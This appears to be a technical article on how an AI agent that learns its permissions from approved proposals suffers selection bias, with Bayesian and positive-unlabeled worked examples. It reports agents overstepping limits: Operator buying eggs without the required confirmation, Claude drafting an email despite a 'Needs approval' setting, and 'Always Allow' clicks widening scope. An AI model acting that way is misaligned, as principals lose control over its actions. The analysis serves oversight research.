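# Selection bias when an agent infers its permissions from its own approved proposals

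## The setting: an agent that proposes, a person who approves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. The answers form a record, which the agent (or the software that supervises it) can use to decide which later actions don't need approval. But the record covers only the actions the agent chose to propose, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of all the actions it could take, and it usually contains few refusals. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias.

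Suppose a purchasing assistant orders supplies for one person. It has asked about four purchases, of 20, 35, 40 and 50 dollars, and the person has approved all four. The person has a spending limit in mind, or would settle on one if pressed, but has never told the assistant. The assistant now has to decide whether to ask before making a purchase of 45 dollars, and then one of 80.

The *principal* is the person whose permission counts and who approves or refuses the agent's proposals. A *proposal* is an act that the agent puts to the principal before carrying it out. The *permitted set* contains every act the principal would allow on proper consideration, whether or not the agent has ever proposed it. In the example, it might contain every purchase up to 60 dollars, or up to 600. The agent can't see this set directly, so it relies on an estimate of where the set ends, called the *inferred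 boundary*. The *proposal policy* is the rule or habit that determines which acts the agent proposes, and how often. It can be unwritten, as when an assistant mostly proposes buying printer paper because that is mostly what its owner wants.

Approvals serve here as evidence of what the principal permits. The problem of inferring permissions from them arises on any view of what makes a permission valid, so it requires no theory of consent, but it does require distinguishing a click from a considered judgment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to answer about every action approved 40% of those seven extras. Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") and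 then approved 67% of the extras that their own rules sent back to them. The comparison is not clean, because people with a "never" rule saw no question to refuse, which explains some of the gap, and because Yan recruited part of the second group later. Still, 60% of all the extras in that group went through. Since both groups faced the same actions, the way of asking seems to have affected the answers.

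An agent that relies on an inferred boundary can go wrong in two directions. *Overreach* is acting without asking where the act lies outside the permitted set. *Needless asking* is asking about, or forgoing, an act that lies inside it. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) has an example of overreach and something close to needless asking. The columnist told Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking, although OpenAI's safeguards called for a confirmation before any purchase. The same columnist counted Operator's constant pauses to ask for information, such as a login, among its biggest limitations. (Yan uses "overreach" differently, for any act beyond the assigned task. A principal may well permit such an act: 30 of the 34 people who answered every question let the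 agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested.)

An agent can easily avoid either error alone, by always asking or by never asking. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a permission layer for agents' tools, aims for both no silent escalation and few interruptions, and describes the two aims as conflicting. A needless question about a 45-dollar purchase takes a few seconds, while an unwanted order for 600 dollars may take a week of returns and phone calls. But people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much, as *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) notes from earlier research, so an agent that asks too often also lowers the value of the approvals it collects.

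### How an act enters the record

Suppose the assistant comes across an 80-dollar desk lamp, which happens only if some task leads it to look at lamps. It then either proposes the lamp or drops it, perhaps because a cheaper one will do or because it expects a refusal. If it drops the lamp, the principal never hears of it and gives no answer. If it proposes the lamp, the principal approves or refuses, and the log may keep or lose that answer.

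Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a typical permission prompt, in which the agent asks to run a project's tests. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about that family of commands, switch to an automatic mode, or say no. The second option saves a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies in later sessions. A plain "no" stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the denial. The prompt has no option to save a refusal, so a user who wants a lasting one writes a separate rule. The settings file can therefore contain a series of approvals and no record of the refusals made alongside them. The event log that Anthropic describes for monitoring includes both, recording each permission decision as "accept" or "reject", together with its source.

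The table below compares the four approved purchases with some others. The refusal at 120 dollars is hypothetical, included to show how logging can affect the record of a refusal.

| Purchase | What the assistant did | What the principal answered | Label in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, $35, $40, $50 | Proposed each one | Approved | Approved |
| $45 | Had no occasion to buy | Nothing | None |
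| $80 | Considered it and dropped it | Nothing | None |
| $300 | Never considered it | Nothing | None |
| $120 (supposed) | Proposed it | Refused | Refused, or none if the log loses refusals |

The purchases at 45, 80 and 300 dollars are unlabelled rather than refused, so the principal might allow all three, or only the cheapest. The branch of machine learning that deals with such data is positive-unlabeled learning, where a program learns from cases known to belong to a class and from others whose status is unknown. The record doesn't show why a case has no label. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives two possible reasons: the case is negative, or it is positive but was not selected for labelling.

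### Why the record contains few refusals

An agent mostly proposes what it expects the principal to approve, even when it isn't trying to manipulate the principal. A refused proposal wastes both parties' time, so a useful assistant avoids proposals that look likely to fail. A single refusal at 90 dollars may be enough to stop it from proposing anything near 90 again. Refusals therefore make later refusals rarer.

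The tasks also repeat, because a household or an office runs out of the same ink, coffee and paper every month. The assistant learns little more about the limit from ten approvals of the same 35-dollar cartridge than from the first.

Software that learns when to request approval can further reduce the number of decisions on record. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) formalizes the whole arrangement. Each input is a proposed action (a tool, its arguments and the resource it affects) and a context (the state of the project, the task and the session history). A human supervisor approves or denies the action. A gateway uses past answers to estimate the probability that the supervisor would approve the next action. It runs the action automatically if the probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and sends it to the supervisor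 only if the probability falls between the two. The supervisor therefore never sees the actions least likely to be approved, which would have produced most of the denials, or the actions most likely to be approved. Ou points out that once the model's confidence about a region of inputs is high enough, the gateway never sends actions from that region to the supervisor again, so a change in the supervisor's tolerance can go unnoticed.

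The missing cases are mostly borderline ones. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which positive cases that resemble negative ones are less likely to be labeled. For example, a disease with fewer symptoms is harder to diagnose. An agent that proposes a purchase only when its confidence is high produces the same pattern, and it leaves out the purchases that would have shown where the limit is. A principal with a limit of 60 dollars and one with a limit of 600 would both have approved purchases of 20, 35, 40 and 50 dollars.

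### Selection bias and the mistakes it invites

Selection bias arises when some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter a sample, and someone draws conclusions without accounting for this. A restaurant owner who asks only the regulars about the food will hear that people like it. The regulars may be honest, but the customers who disliked the food stopped coming. The assistant's record can mislead in the same way even if every approval in it is sincere, because the distortion comes from which questions the assistant asked. More answers of the same kind do not help. After forty approvals below 50 dollars, the assistant would know about as little about the principal's view on 80 dollars as it did after four.

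One mistake is to treat the approval rate for proposed acts as the rate for all acts. The assistant's four approvals out of four don't show that this principal approves nearly everything, because the rate depends on what the assistant proposes. In Yan's study, the 34 participants who answered about every action approved 94% of the acts that the task required and 40% of those beyond it, or roughly 73% of all the acts in the scripted day. An agent that has a 94% approval rate on routine acts and assumes the same rate for unusual ones will overreach.

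The approved acts are also not a random sample of the permitted set. If the four purchases had been drawn at random from everything the principal allows, the absence of any above 50 dollars would suggest a limit not far above 50. Work on learning from examples calls this assumption strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the examples are chosen without regard to the permitted set, so the absence of higher-priced purchases is no evidence of a limit. The assistant's purchases came from a shopping list. If the list held only cheap things, an assistant that took their prices as evidence of a limit would set that limit too low and ask for approval needlessly.

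An assistant that treats acts it has never proposed as refused makes a cruder error with a similar result. According to Bekker and Davis, the simplest and most naive assumption is that every unlabelled case is negative. Their example is the medical record, which usually lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones the patient doesn't have. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so its absence from the record is poor evidence that the patient doesn't have it. Similarly, the assistant should not conclude that the principal objects to a 45-dollar purchase just because it has never proposed one.

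The remaining mistake is to overlook refusals that the principal gave but that are missing from the log. This makes the agent likely to overreach, because an act the principal has already rejected looks like one that has never been proposed. Rules on record-keeping do not necessarily prevent this. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, that would generally require agents acting for a user to keep real-time records of the actions they take. Because a refused proposal never becomes an action, an agent could keep a complete record of its actions that contains no refusals.

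### The question of reach

The agent must decide which acts it may perform without asking when the principal has not already approved them. It has to extend past approvals to some new cases, because no two purchases match in every respect. The seller, the date or the price may differ slightly, and an agent that required an exact match would ask every time. Price alone is not enough to decide which new cases are permitted. A 45-dollar purchase falls between two approved amounts and a 52-dollar one falls just outside them, but a 30-dollar monthly subscription is well inside the range and may still be something the principal would refuse. In Yan's study, 22 of the 34 people who answered every question turned down 12-dollar travel insurance, which cost less than anything in the assistant's record but was not called for by the task.

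Some systems avoid the inference by having the principal state the limits. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a standard for purchases by agents, the user approves either the exact checkout or, in advance, a set of constraints that the checkout must meet. Claude Code's prompt shows, on the option itself, which commands a standing approval will cover. The purchasing assistant has only four prices to infer from, with no stated limit or printed scope.

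When nobody states how far a permission extends, it can become very broad by default. Li and colleagues describe a user who clicks "Always Allow" when an agent wants to email one report. That click authorizes all future emails, to any recipient and with any attachment. In another case, the user approves a file search while the agent is looking for pricing data in a sales folder, and the same permission later lets it search the entire home directory. Permissions can also carry over to later tasks. In a hypothetical example from the Fortune article, a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. An authorization from weeks earlier may still give the agent a valid access token, so if the agent orders the shirt anyway, the retailer's system accepts the order.

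Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that update their rules based on what the user allows or denies, with no way for the user to prevent or undo the update. They write that those designs assume one decision carries over to all future circumstances. They also tested five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

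Inference from past answers can work reasonably well. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the decisions of 205 participants to build a model that predicts whether a person will let an agent share a given piece of data, and it was right 85.1% of the time. But the researchers wrote the scenarios, so no agent had filtered them by what it expected the participant to accept. Evidence from cases where an agent does filter its proposals is scarce. Ou found no public dataset that follows one supervisor's decisions over the course of a project. Whether the purchasing assistant can infer that 80 dollars is allowed depends partly on why it proposed those four purchases and no others, which the prices don't show.

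## What the same approvals imply, depending on how the proposals were chosen

Bayesian inference offers a way to calculate what four approved purchases imply about a purchase that the assistant has never proposed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only price matters and that the principal allows every purchase up to some limit L. Each possible value of L is then a hypothesis about the permitted set. The assistant starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which reflects what it believed before any approvals. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of obtaining this record if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

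P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, x is the record, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′. The left-hand side is the posterior probability of h given x. To judge whether a 100-dollar purchase is permitted, the assistant adds up the posterior probabilities of all limits of 100 dollars or more.

The way the assistant chose its proposals affects the inference through the likelihood. Navarro, Dry and Lee point out in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that every theory of learning assumes something about where the observations came from. In their example, European ornithologists in the 17th century had seen very many white swans and none of any other colour. The conclusion that all swans are white was wrong because Australian swans differ from European ones.

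### Weak and strong sampling

*The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories* (Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2013) illustrates weak and strong sampling with a parent teaching a child the word "ball". In weak sampling, the parent picks toys at random from the child's room and says whether each one is a ball. The parent could instead show the child many balls and no other toys, which is strong sampling.

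Under weak sampling, the example would have come up whatever the word meant, so all that matters is whether a hypothesis is consistent with it:

P(x | h) = constant if x is in h, and 0 otherwise

Under strong sampling, the example is a random draw from the set itself. If the set has |h| members and each is equally likely to come up, then:

P(x | h) = 1/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise

For the spending limit, the size |h| is the length of the range from 0 to L, which is just L. With n independent examples, the likelihood under strong sampling is 1/|h| multiplied by itself n times. Two hypotheses that both contain all the examples therefore compare as follows:

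P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = (|h₂| / |h₁|)ⁿ × P(h₁) / P(h₂)

This is the size principle, which says that every example that fits both a smaller and a larger hypothesis raises the odds of the smaller one. Each approval at or below 50 dollars doubles the odds of a 50-dollar limit against a 100-dollar limit, so four approvals multiply them by 16. Against a limit of 1,000 dollars, the factor is 20 per approval, or 160,000 after four. If the assistant had drawn its purchases at random from everything up to 1,000 dollars, the chance of four in a row at 50 or below would be 1 in 160,000. Under weak sampling the factor is always 1, so the approvals don't favour either hypothesis.

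### The spending limit worked out

Suppose first that the assistant considers every limit from 0 to 1,000 dollars equally likely. The prior probability that the limit is at least 100 dollars is 90%. Under weak sampling, the four approvals eliminate all limits below 50 and leave the others as they were:

P(L ≥ 100 | x) = ∫₁₀₀¹⁰⁰⁰ dL / ∫₅₀¹⁰⁰⁰ dL = 900/950 = 94.7%

Under strong sampling, each remaining limit also has a weight of 1/L for each of the four purchases:

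P(L ≥ 100 | x) = ∫₁₀₀¹⁰⁰⁰ L⁻⁴ dL / ∫₅₀¹⁰⁰⁰ L⁻⁴ dL = (100⁻³ − 1000⁻³) / (50⁻³ − 1000⁻³) = 12.5%

A uniform prior puts half its weight on limits above 500 dollars, which is generous for a household that buys printer paper. A log-uniform prior gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a limit between 10 and 100 dollars is as probable as one between 100 and 1,000. Its density is proportional to 1/L, and the prior probability of a limit of at least 100 dollars is 50%. The same two calculations give:

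Weak: ∫₁₀₀¹⁰⁰⁰ L⁻¹ dL / ∫₅₀¹⁰⁰⁰ L⁻¹ dL = ln 10 / ln 20 = 76.9%

Strong: ∫₁₀₀¹⁰⁰⁰ L⁻⁵ dL / ∫₅₀¹⁰⁰⁰ L⁻⁵ dL = (100⁻⁴ − 1000⁻⁴) / (50⁻⁴ − 1000⁻⁴) = 6.2%

| Prior for the limit | Before the approvals | After, weak sampling | After, strong sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $0 to $1,000 | 90% | 94.7% | 12.5% |
| Log-uniform, $10 to $1,000 | 50% | 76.9% | 6.2% |

With either prior, the same four approvals make a 100-dollar purchase look safer under weak sampling and much riskier under strong sampling. The gap widens with more approvals. After eight approvals, none above 50 dollars, the uniform prior still gives 94.7% under weak sampling but only 0.8% under strong sampling.

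### Mixing the two

Navarro and colleagues doubt that real observations are often purely one or the other. They imagine someone learning how strong beer is, whose first four beers are all Australian, two of them the same brand, with about 4.5% alcohol. Four independent draws from all the world's beers would be good evidence that beer is always between 4% and 5%. But the second glass of the same brand adds nothing, and the others probably came from similar bars, so the drinker shouldn't be astonished by a Belgian beer of 8.5%. Navarro and colleagues therefore let each observation be strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise:

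P(x | h, θ) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise

X is the set of everything that could have come up, in this case all purchases up to 1,000 dollars. Setting θ to 0 gives weak sampling, and 1 gives strong sampling. Even a small θ changes the result substantially. With the uniform prior, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the probability of a limit of at least 100 dollars from 94.7% to 56%. At θ = 0.5 the probability is 16.6%, close to the figure for strong sampling. An assistant that gives strong sampling a small weight as a precaution is therefore making a large assumption about its own record.

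### Which assumption fits an agent that chose its own proposals

Weak sampling is the better starting point. Psychologists have studied a close parallel, in which a learner finds examples of a new word either by watching a teacher pick them or by guessing. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, describe the reasoning behind the original experiment, by Xu and Tenenbaum. The teacher knows what the word means, so the teacher's examples count as draws from the true category. The guessing learner doesn't know, so the learner's correct guesses count as draws from the whole range of possibilities that only later received a label. (People do tend to generalize more narrowly from a teacher's examples, though Lewis and Frank found a smaller effect than the original.)

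An agent that proposes purchases is in the position of the guessing learner. It avoids purchases that it expects the principal to refuse, but unlike the teacher, it bases those expectations on its own inferred boundary, and the permitted set may extend well beyond that. If the agent applied the size principle to its record of approvals, it would treat its own caution as evidence of the principal's wishes and become more cautious still, although the principal had refused nothing.

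The principal can also supply strong samples directly. If the principal writes, "You can always buy things like these", and lists four items chosen as typical of what is allowed, the range of those items gives some evidence about the limit.

A short calculation shows why the proposal policy drops out when the record is complete. Let q(p) be the probability that the assistant's next proposal has price p. If the log keeps every proposal with its answer, then for any limit of 50 dollars or more the probability of the record is

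q(20) × q(35) × q(40) × q(50)

and for any lower limit it is zero. The limit L does not appear in the product. This is weak sampling, and it holds for a timid policy and for one that ranges up to 1,000 dollars. (In the second case the low prices were luck, and a refusal would have been in the log had there been one.) If the assistant never proposed more than 50 dollars, the approvals show that the limit is at least 50 and nothing else. The 94.7% and the 76.9% differ only because the priors differ above 50 dollars.

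### When the record loses refusals

The conclusion changes if refusals never reach the record. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, provide a general way to handle missing observations. They define a survivor function S(d), which equals 1 if an observation d could have entered the record and 0 if something would have kept it out. The posterior is then

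P(h | d, S) ∝ S(d) P(d | h) P(h)

Everything in the record has S(d) = 1, so the extra factor would make no difference if the likelihood stayed the same. It matters because the observations that can survive must have probabilities that add up to one under each hypothesis:

P(d | h, S) = S(d) P(d | h) / Σ S(d′) P(d′ | h)

Hayes and colleagues describe the same idea in words, as random sampling from only the uncensored observations. In weak sampling, S(d) is 1 for everything, and in strong sampling it is 1 only for members of the category.

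Hayes and colleagues contrast two kinds of selection, using an imaginary island where scientists find that a sample of small birds all have "plaxium blood". In category sampling, the scientists had time to test only small birds. In property sampling, they kept only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium. The sample looks the same either way. But under property sampling, if large birds also had plaxium blood, some should have turned up in the sample. Hayes and colleagues call the absence of large birds in this case implicit negative evidence. Under category sampling, that absence isn't evidence about large birds' blood, because none were tested.

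An assistant that never proposes a purchase over 50 dollars is doing category sampling. Its survivor function is 1 for purchases up to 50 dollars, whether they are approved or refused, and 0 above that. An assistant that proposes purchases across the whole range, but whose log drops refusals, produces a property sample. Its survivor function is 1 for approved purchases and 0 for refused ones. The file where Claude Code saves standing approvals has the same kind of gap as this log, because it leaves out one-time refusals.

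Let Q(L) be the share of the assistant's proposals that cost L or less. If the log keeps only approvals, each entry is drawn from the approved proposals with probability q(p)/Q(L), so the likelihood of n entries is proportional to 1/Q(L)ⁿ. If the assistant proposed evenly from 0 to 1,000 dollars, Q(L) is L/1,000, and the calculation is the same as under strong sampling, giving 12.5%. The absence of large purchases is then good evidence of a low limit, because the assistant did propose them and the principal must have turned them down. If the assistant proposed nothing above 50 dollars, Q(L) is 1 for every limit that is still possible, and the probability returns to 94.7%.

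Most agents will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the assistant proposed amounts spread evenly up to 200 dollars and the log dropped the refusals. The uniform prior then gives a 25% chance that the limit is at least 100 dollars. Nobody can tell from the record whether the limit is 200 dollars or 1,000, because the assistant never proposed an amount between the two.

How often the agent proposes expensive things also matters. In the model of Hayes and colleagues, the likelihood under property sampling includes the base rate of each kind of case, so the absence of a rare kind counts for little. Suppose that 99% of the assistant's proposals cost 50 dollars or less and the other 1% are spread evenly up to 1,000. Four logged approvals, all at 50 or below, favour a 50-dollar limit over a 1,000-dollar limit by a factor of only 1.04. After 400 such approvals the factor is about 56. (Methods that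 weight cases by their chance of selection, covered in the next section, build on the same quantity.)

Keeping a count of proposals is much easier than reconstructing the policy, and it can reverse the conclusion even without any detail about what the principal refused. Suppose again that the assistant's proposals were spread evenly up to 1,000 dollars, and that the log shows the four approvals but a separate counter shows 40 proposals. The principal must have refused the other 36, which has probability proportional to (1 − L/1,000)³⁶. With the uniform prior, the chance that the limit is at least 100 dollars is then 13.5%. If the counter shows only four proposals, the principal refused none, and the chance is 94.7%.

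### When the selection process can be ignored

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the standard answer in statistics to when an analyst can ignore how data went missing. For Bayesian inference, it is sufficient that the data are "missing at random" and that the parameters of the process that causes the gaps are "distinct" from the parameters the analyst wants to learn about.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, since the gaps can be highly systematic. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) define it to mean that, with the observed data held fixed, the probability of this particular pattern of gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. They also prove that if the selection parameters and the parameters of interest are distinct, meaning independent in the prior, a Bayesian analyst reaches the same posterior with or without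 a model of the selection process. This is because the likelihood splits into one factor for each set of parameters, and the selection factor cancels when the posterior is rescaled.

For the purchasing assistant, the missing values are the answers the principal would have given to purchases the assistant never proposed. Suppose the assistant chose its proposals using only the current task and the answers already in its log. The missing answers then couldn't have influenced its choices, so the data are missing at random. This holds even if the assistant is refused at 90 dollars and never again proposes a purchase near that price, provided that the refusal is in the record.

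This supports a defence of agents that learn from their own approvals. An agent that reasons correctly about its own proposal policy is uninformed about the acts it never proposed, but its record does not mislead it. Above 50 dollars it has only its prior, cut off at 50 and rescaled, and it can tell this. Applying the approval rate for routine acts to unusual ones is therefore a reasoning error that the record does not force on the agent.

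The defence is sound, but it makes the decision depend on the prior. An agent with the uniform prior is 94.7% confident about a 100-dollar purchase even though this principal has never answered a proposal above 50 dollars. If its developer chose too generous a prior, the agent will overreach, and no number of further approvals for ink and paper will correct the error. A wide posterior is a reason to ask, but an agent that checks only whether the probability exceeds a threshold won't notice how wide the posterior is.

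The defence also fails if either of Rubin's conditions fails. Unlogged refusals violate "missing at random" because the answers are missing due to being refusals. An assistant that spread its proposals evenly up to 1,000 dollars and overlooked the missing refusals would be 94.7% confident when it should be 12.5% confident.

Hidden hints are harder to detect. Suppose that in an earlier session the assistant read a message from the principal complaining about last month's card bill, and so proposed only cheap purchases. A later session has the four approvals but not the message. The choice of proposals now carries information about the limit, because the earlier session knew something about the missing answers. Suppose also that such a message arrives if and only if the limit is below 100 dollars, and that the assistant always responds by keeping its proposals at 50 dollars or below. Without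 the message, four purchases in a row would all be 50 dollars or below one time in five. The odds in favour of a limit of at least 100 dollars then fall from 18 to 1 to 3.6 to 1, which lowers the probability from 94.7% to 78%. Saving the message with the approvals would solve the problem, because the hint would then be part of the observed data.

A developer can break the distinctness condition without sending the assistant any message. Suppose a company gives its more cautious purchasing assistant to customers on tight budgets. The assistant's caution is then evidence that the customer's spending limit is low, and an assistant that treats its policy as unrelated to its customer will estimate that limit too high.

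The agent can't tell from the record alone whether the conditions hold. As Seaman and colleagues note, ignorability in Rubin's sense is a property of the model the analyst assumes, whether or not that model is correct. An agent can assume that nothing hidden shaped its proposals, calculate correctly, and still reach a wrong conclusion. The problem is worse for an agent built on a language model, because its proposal policy may be a habit from training that nobody wrote down.

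### What a run of approvals says about the refusal rate

Sometimes the agent needs to know only how often the principal would refuse, and not where the limit lies. Suppose that it has made 60 proposals and the principal has approved all of them. If each proposal had the same independent probability r of a refusal, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound on r:

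r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which is 5% for 60 approvals. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a serious complication. The exact formula is better for short records. It shows that four approvals out of four are compatible with a refusal rate of up to 53%.

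Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) report in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on the rate gives an upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. They also show that the bound depends heavily on the prior. In one example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%. With only ten observations, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral give upper bounds from almost zero to 24%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state and use what they know beforehand, and should not choose a prior merely because it looks cautious.

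Whichever version the agent uses, the bound applies only to acts drawn in the same way as the 60 it proposed. Sixty approvals of the same ink cartridge are closer to one trial than to sixty. Suppose one in ten of the agent's later purchases is of a kind it never proposed before. The old bound doesn't cover these purchases, and the principal might refuse all of them. The upper bound on the refusal rate is therefore 100% for the new kinds of purchase, and the overall upper bound rises from about 5% to about 14%.

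## Estimating permission for acts that were rarely or never proposed

To estimate how many rarely or never proposed acts the principal would permit, the assistant needs the approvals it has received, a list of the acts it could have proposed, and the chance that it would have proposed each one.

Suppose the log keeps only acts that the principal approved or that the assistant went on to carry out. The assistant can use positive-unlabeled learning to compare this log with a list of every occasion on which a task made a purchase possible. The approvals are the positive cases, and everything else on the list, whether refused or never proposed, is unlabeled.

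It fits less well if the log also records refusals, because the assistant then has examples of both answers and can use ordinary methods for missing data. It doesn't fit at all if nobody keeps the list of opportunities, because the assistant then has only approvals. That is the setting of one-class learning, where a program draws a boundary around examples of a single class.

### Which permitted acts get a label

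Let y = 1 if the principal would permit an act, and y = 0 otherwise. Let s = 1 if the log shows the act as approved, and s = 0 if the log shows nothing. The attributes of the act, such as its price, category and seller, are x. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, define the propensity as the probability that a permitted act gets a label:

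e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

If the principal approves every permitted act the assistant proposes and the log keeps every approval, then e(x) is the probability that the assistant proposes a permitted act with attributes x.

Most methods in the field assume that labelled examples are "selected completely at random", so that e(x) is the same constant c for every permitted act. It follows that

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

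For example, suppose 30% of all permitted acts end up in the log, and one kind of purchase appears there in 15% of its opportunities. The principal would then permit half of the purchases of that kind. Even without knowing c, the assistant could rank kinds of purchase by how likely the principal is to permit them by counting how often each appears.

The assumption fails when an agent proposes what it is confident about, because borderline acts then have a lower propensity. Bekker and Davis formalize this pattern as the "probabilistic gap" assumption, in which the propensity rises with the difference between P(y = 1 | x) and P(y = 0 | x). The ranking still holds in that case, but only if the agent's confidence follows the principal's actual wishes. An assistant that wrongly believes its principal dislikes subscriptions will seldom propose one, so subscriptions will rank last even if the principal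 would have readily approved them.

A weaker assumption, "selected at random", allows the propensity to vary with the attributes x. It requires only that, among acts with the same attributes, selection doesn't depend on how likely the act is to be permitted. The assistant that proposed cheap purchases because of an unsaved message about the card bill would violate even this assumption.

### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

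If the assistant proposes one in a hundred of the permitted acts of some kind, each approval represents about a hundred permitted acts, 99 of which it never proposed. Inverse-propensity weighting applies this reasoning to the whole record. The estimated share of n opportunities that the principal would permit is

(1/n) Σ sᵢ / e(xᵢ)

The expected value of sᵢ is yᵢ × e(xᵢ), so on average the propensity cancels and leaves the true share. Bekker and colleagues prove the same for the error of a classifier that predicts which acts are permitted. Let δ₁ be the cost of the classifier's prediction if the act is permitted, and δ₀ the cost if it isn't. Their estimate of the average cost is

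(1/n) Σ [ sᵢ (δ₁/eᵢ + (1 − 1/eᵢ) δ₀) + (1 − sᵢ) δ₀ ]

When the propensity is 0.01, each approval counts as 100 permitted acts and minus 99 forbidden ones. The negative weight corrects for the last term, which treats every unlabelled act as forbidden, including the 99 permitted acts that the assistant didn't propose.

### An example with three kinds of purchase

Suppose the assistant now buys for an office and logs both approvals and refusals. It has 1,000 opportunities each to buy supplies, equipment and subscriptions. It proposes supplies 500 times and equipment 10 times, and it never proposes a subscription.

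| Purchase | Opportunities | Chance of a proposal | Approvals | Estimated number permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 1,000 | 0.5 | 450 of 500 | 450 / 0.5 = 900 |
| Equipment | 1,000 | 0.01 | 4 of 10 | 4 / 0.01 = 400 |
| Subscriptions | 1,000 | 0 | None of none | Anything from 0 to 1,000 |

The raw approval rate of 89% (454 out of 510) mostly describes supplies, which account for 500 of the 510 proposals. Weighting gives an estimate of 1,300 permitted acts among the 2,000 opportunities for supplies and equipment, or 65%. For all three kinds together, the assistant can only calculate bounds. The share ranges from 43% (1,300 out of 3,000) if the principal would refuse every subscription to 77% (2,300 out of 3,000) if the principal would permit them all. Further proposals of supplies and equipment would make these two figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

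Assuming selection completely at random would produce a different error. The log records approvals for 0.4% of the 1,000 opportunities to buy equipment. If the assistant took c to be 0.5, which is correct for supplies, it would conclude that the principal permits only 8 of those purchases, when the weighted estimate is 400. It would then ask needlessly or stop buying equipment.

The estimate for equipment is very uncertain because it depends on only ten answers. An exact 95% confidence interval for four approvals out of ten runs from 12% to 74%. Even if the figure for supplies were exactly right, the combined 65% could be anything from 51% to 82%, and the bounds for all three kinds would widen to 34% and 88%. One different answer about equipment would have moved the combined estimate by five percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point for one about supplies. To estimate the equipment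 approval rate to within ten points either way, the assistant needs about 92 equipment proposals, which would take 9,200 opportunities at the rate at which it now proposes equipment.

The logged refusals do help. Without them, the assistant would have only the four approvals and the propensity of 0.01, and the interval for equipment would run from 11% to 100%, because the assistant couldn't rule out that it had proposed very few items and that all of them were approved.

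Bekker and colleagues also give a bound on the weighted estimate's error, but it leaves out the propensities and fails here. It would put the error for supplies and equipment within three percentage points, with 95% probability. However, if the log keeps only approvals, the random choice of which acts to propose is enough to give the estimate a standard deviation of about ten points. An approval with a small propensity gets a large weight, so a few of them can change the estimate a lot, and a valid bound has to allow for that.

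### When the agent doesn't know its propensities

The example assumes that the assistant knows how often it proposes each kind of purchase. If it doesn't, it can't work out from the log alone how often each kind is permitted. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, note that the data show only the product of the propensity and the probability that a case is positive. In the example, the log shows approved equipment purchases in 0.4% of opportunities. The principal could permit 40% of them and the assistant propose 1%, or the principal could permit 1% and the assistant propose 40%. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if both probabilities follow logistic curves, a common statistical model, the data determine the two curves but not which one describes permission and which describes proposals.

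Bekker and colleagues separate the propensity from the classification by assuming that the propensity depends on fewer attributes. This assumption fits a doctor who never saw some of the test results, but it fits an agent that tries to predict approval less well, because the agent will use everything it can observe about an act.

An agent is better placed than most statisticians to learn the propensities, because they describe its own behaviour. If a program decides by lottery whether to propose an act, it can record the exact probability. For an agent built on a language model, a developer could rerun it many times in the same situation and count the proposals. The count has to be accurate for rare acts. If the true propensity for equipment is 0.01 and the assistant believes it is 0.005, it will estimate from the four approvals that 800 purchases were permitted, rather than 400.

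### Acts that the agent never proposes

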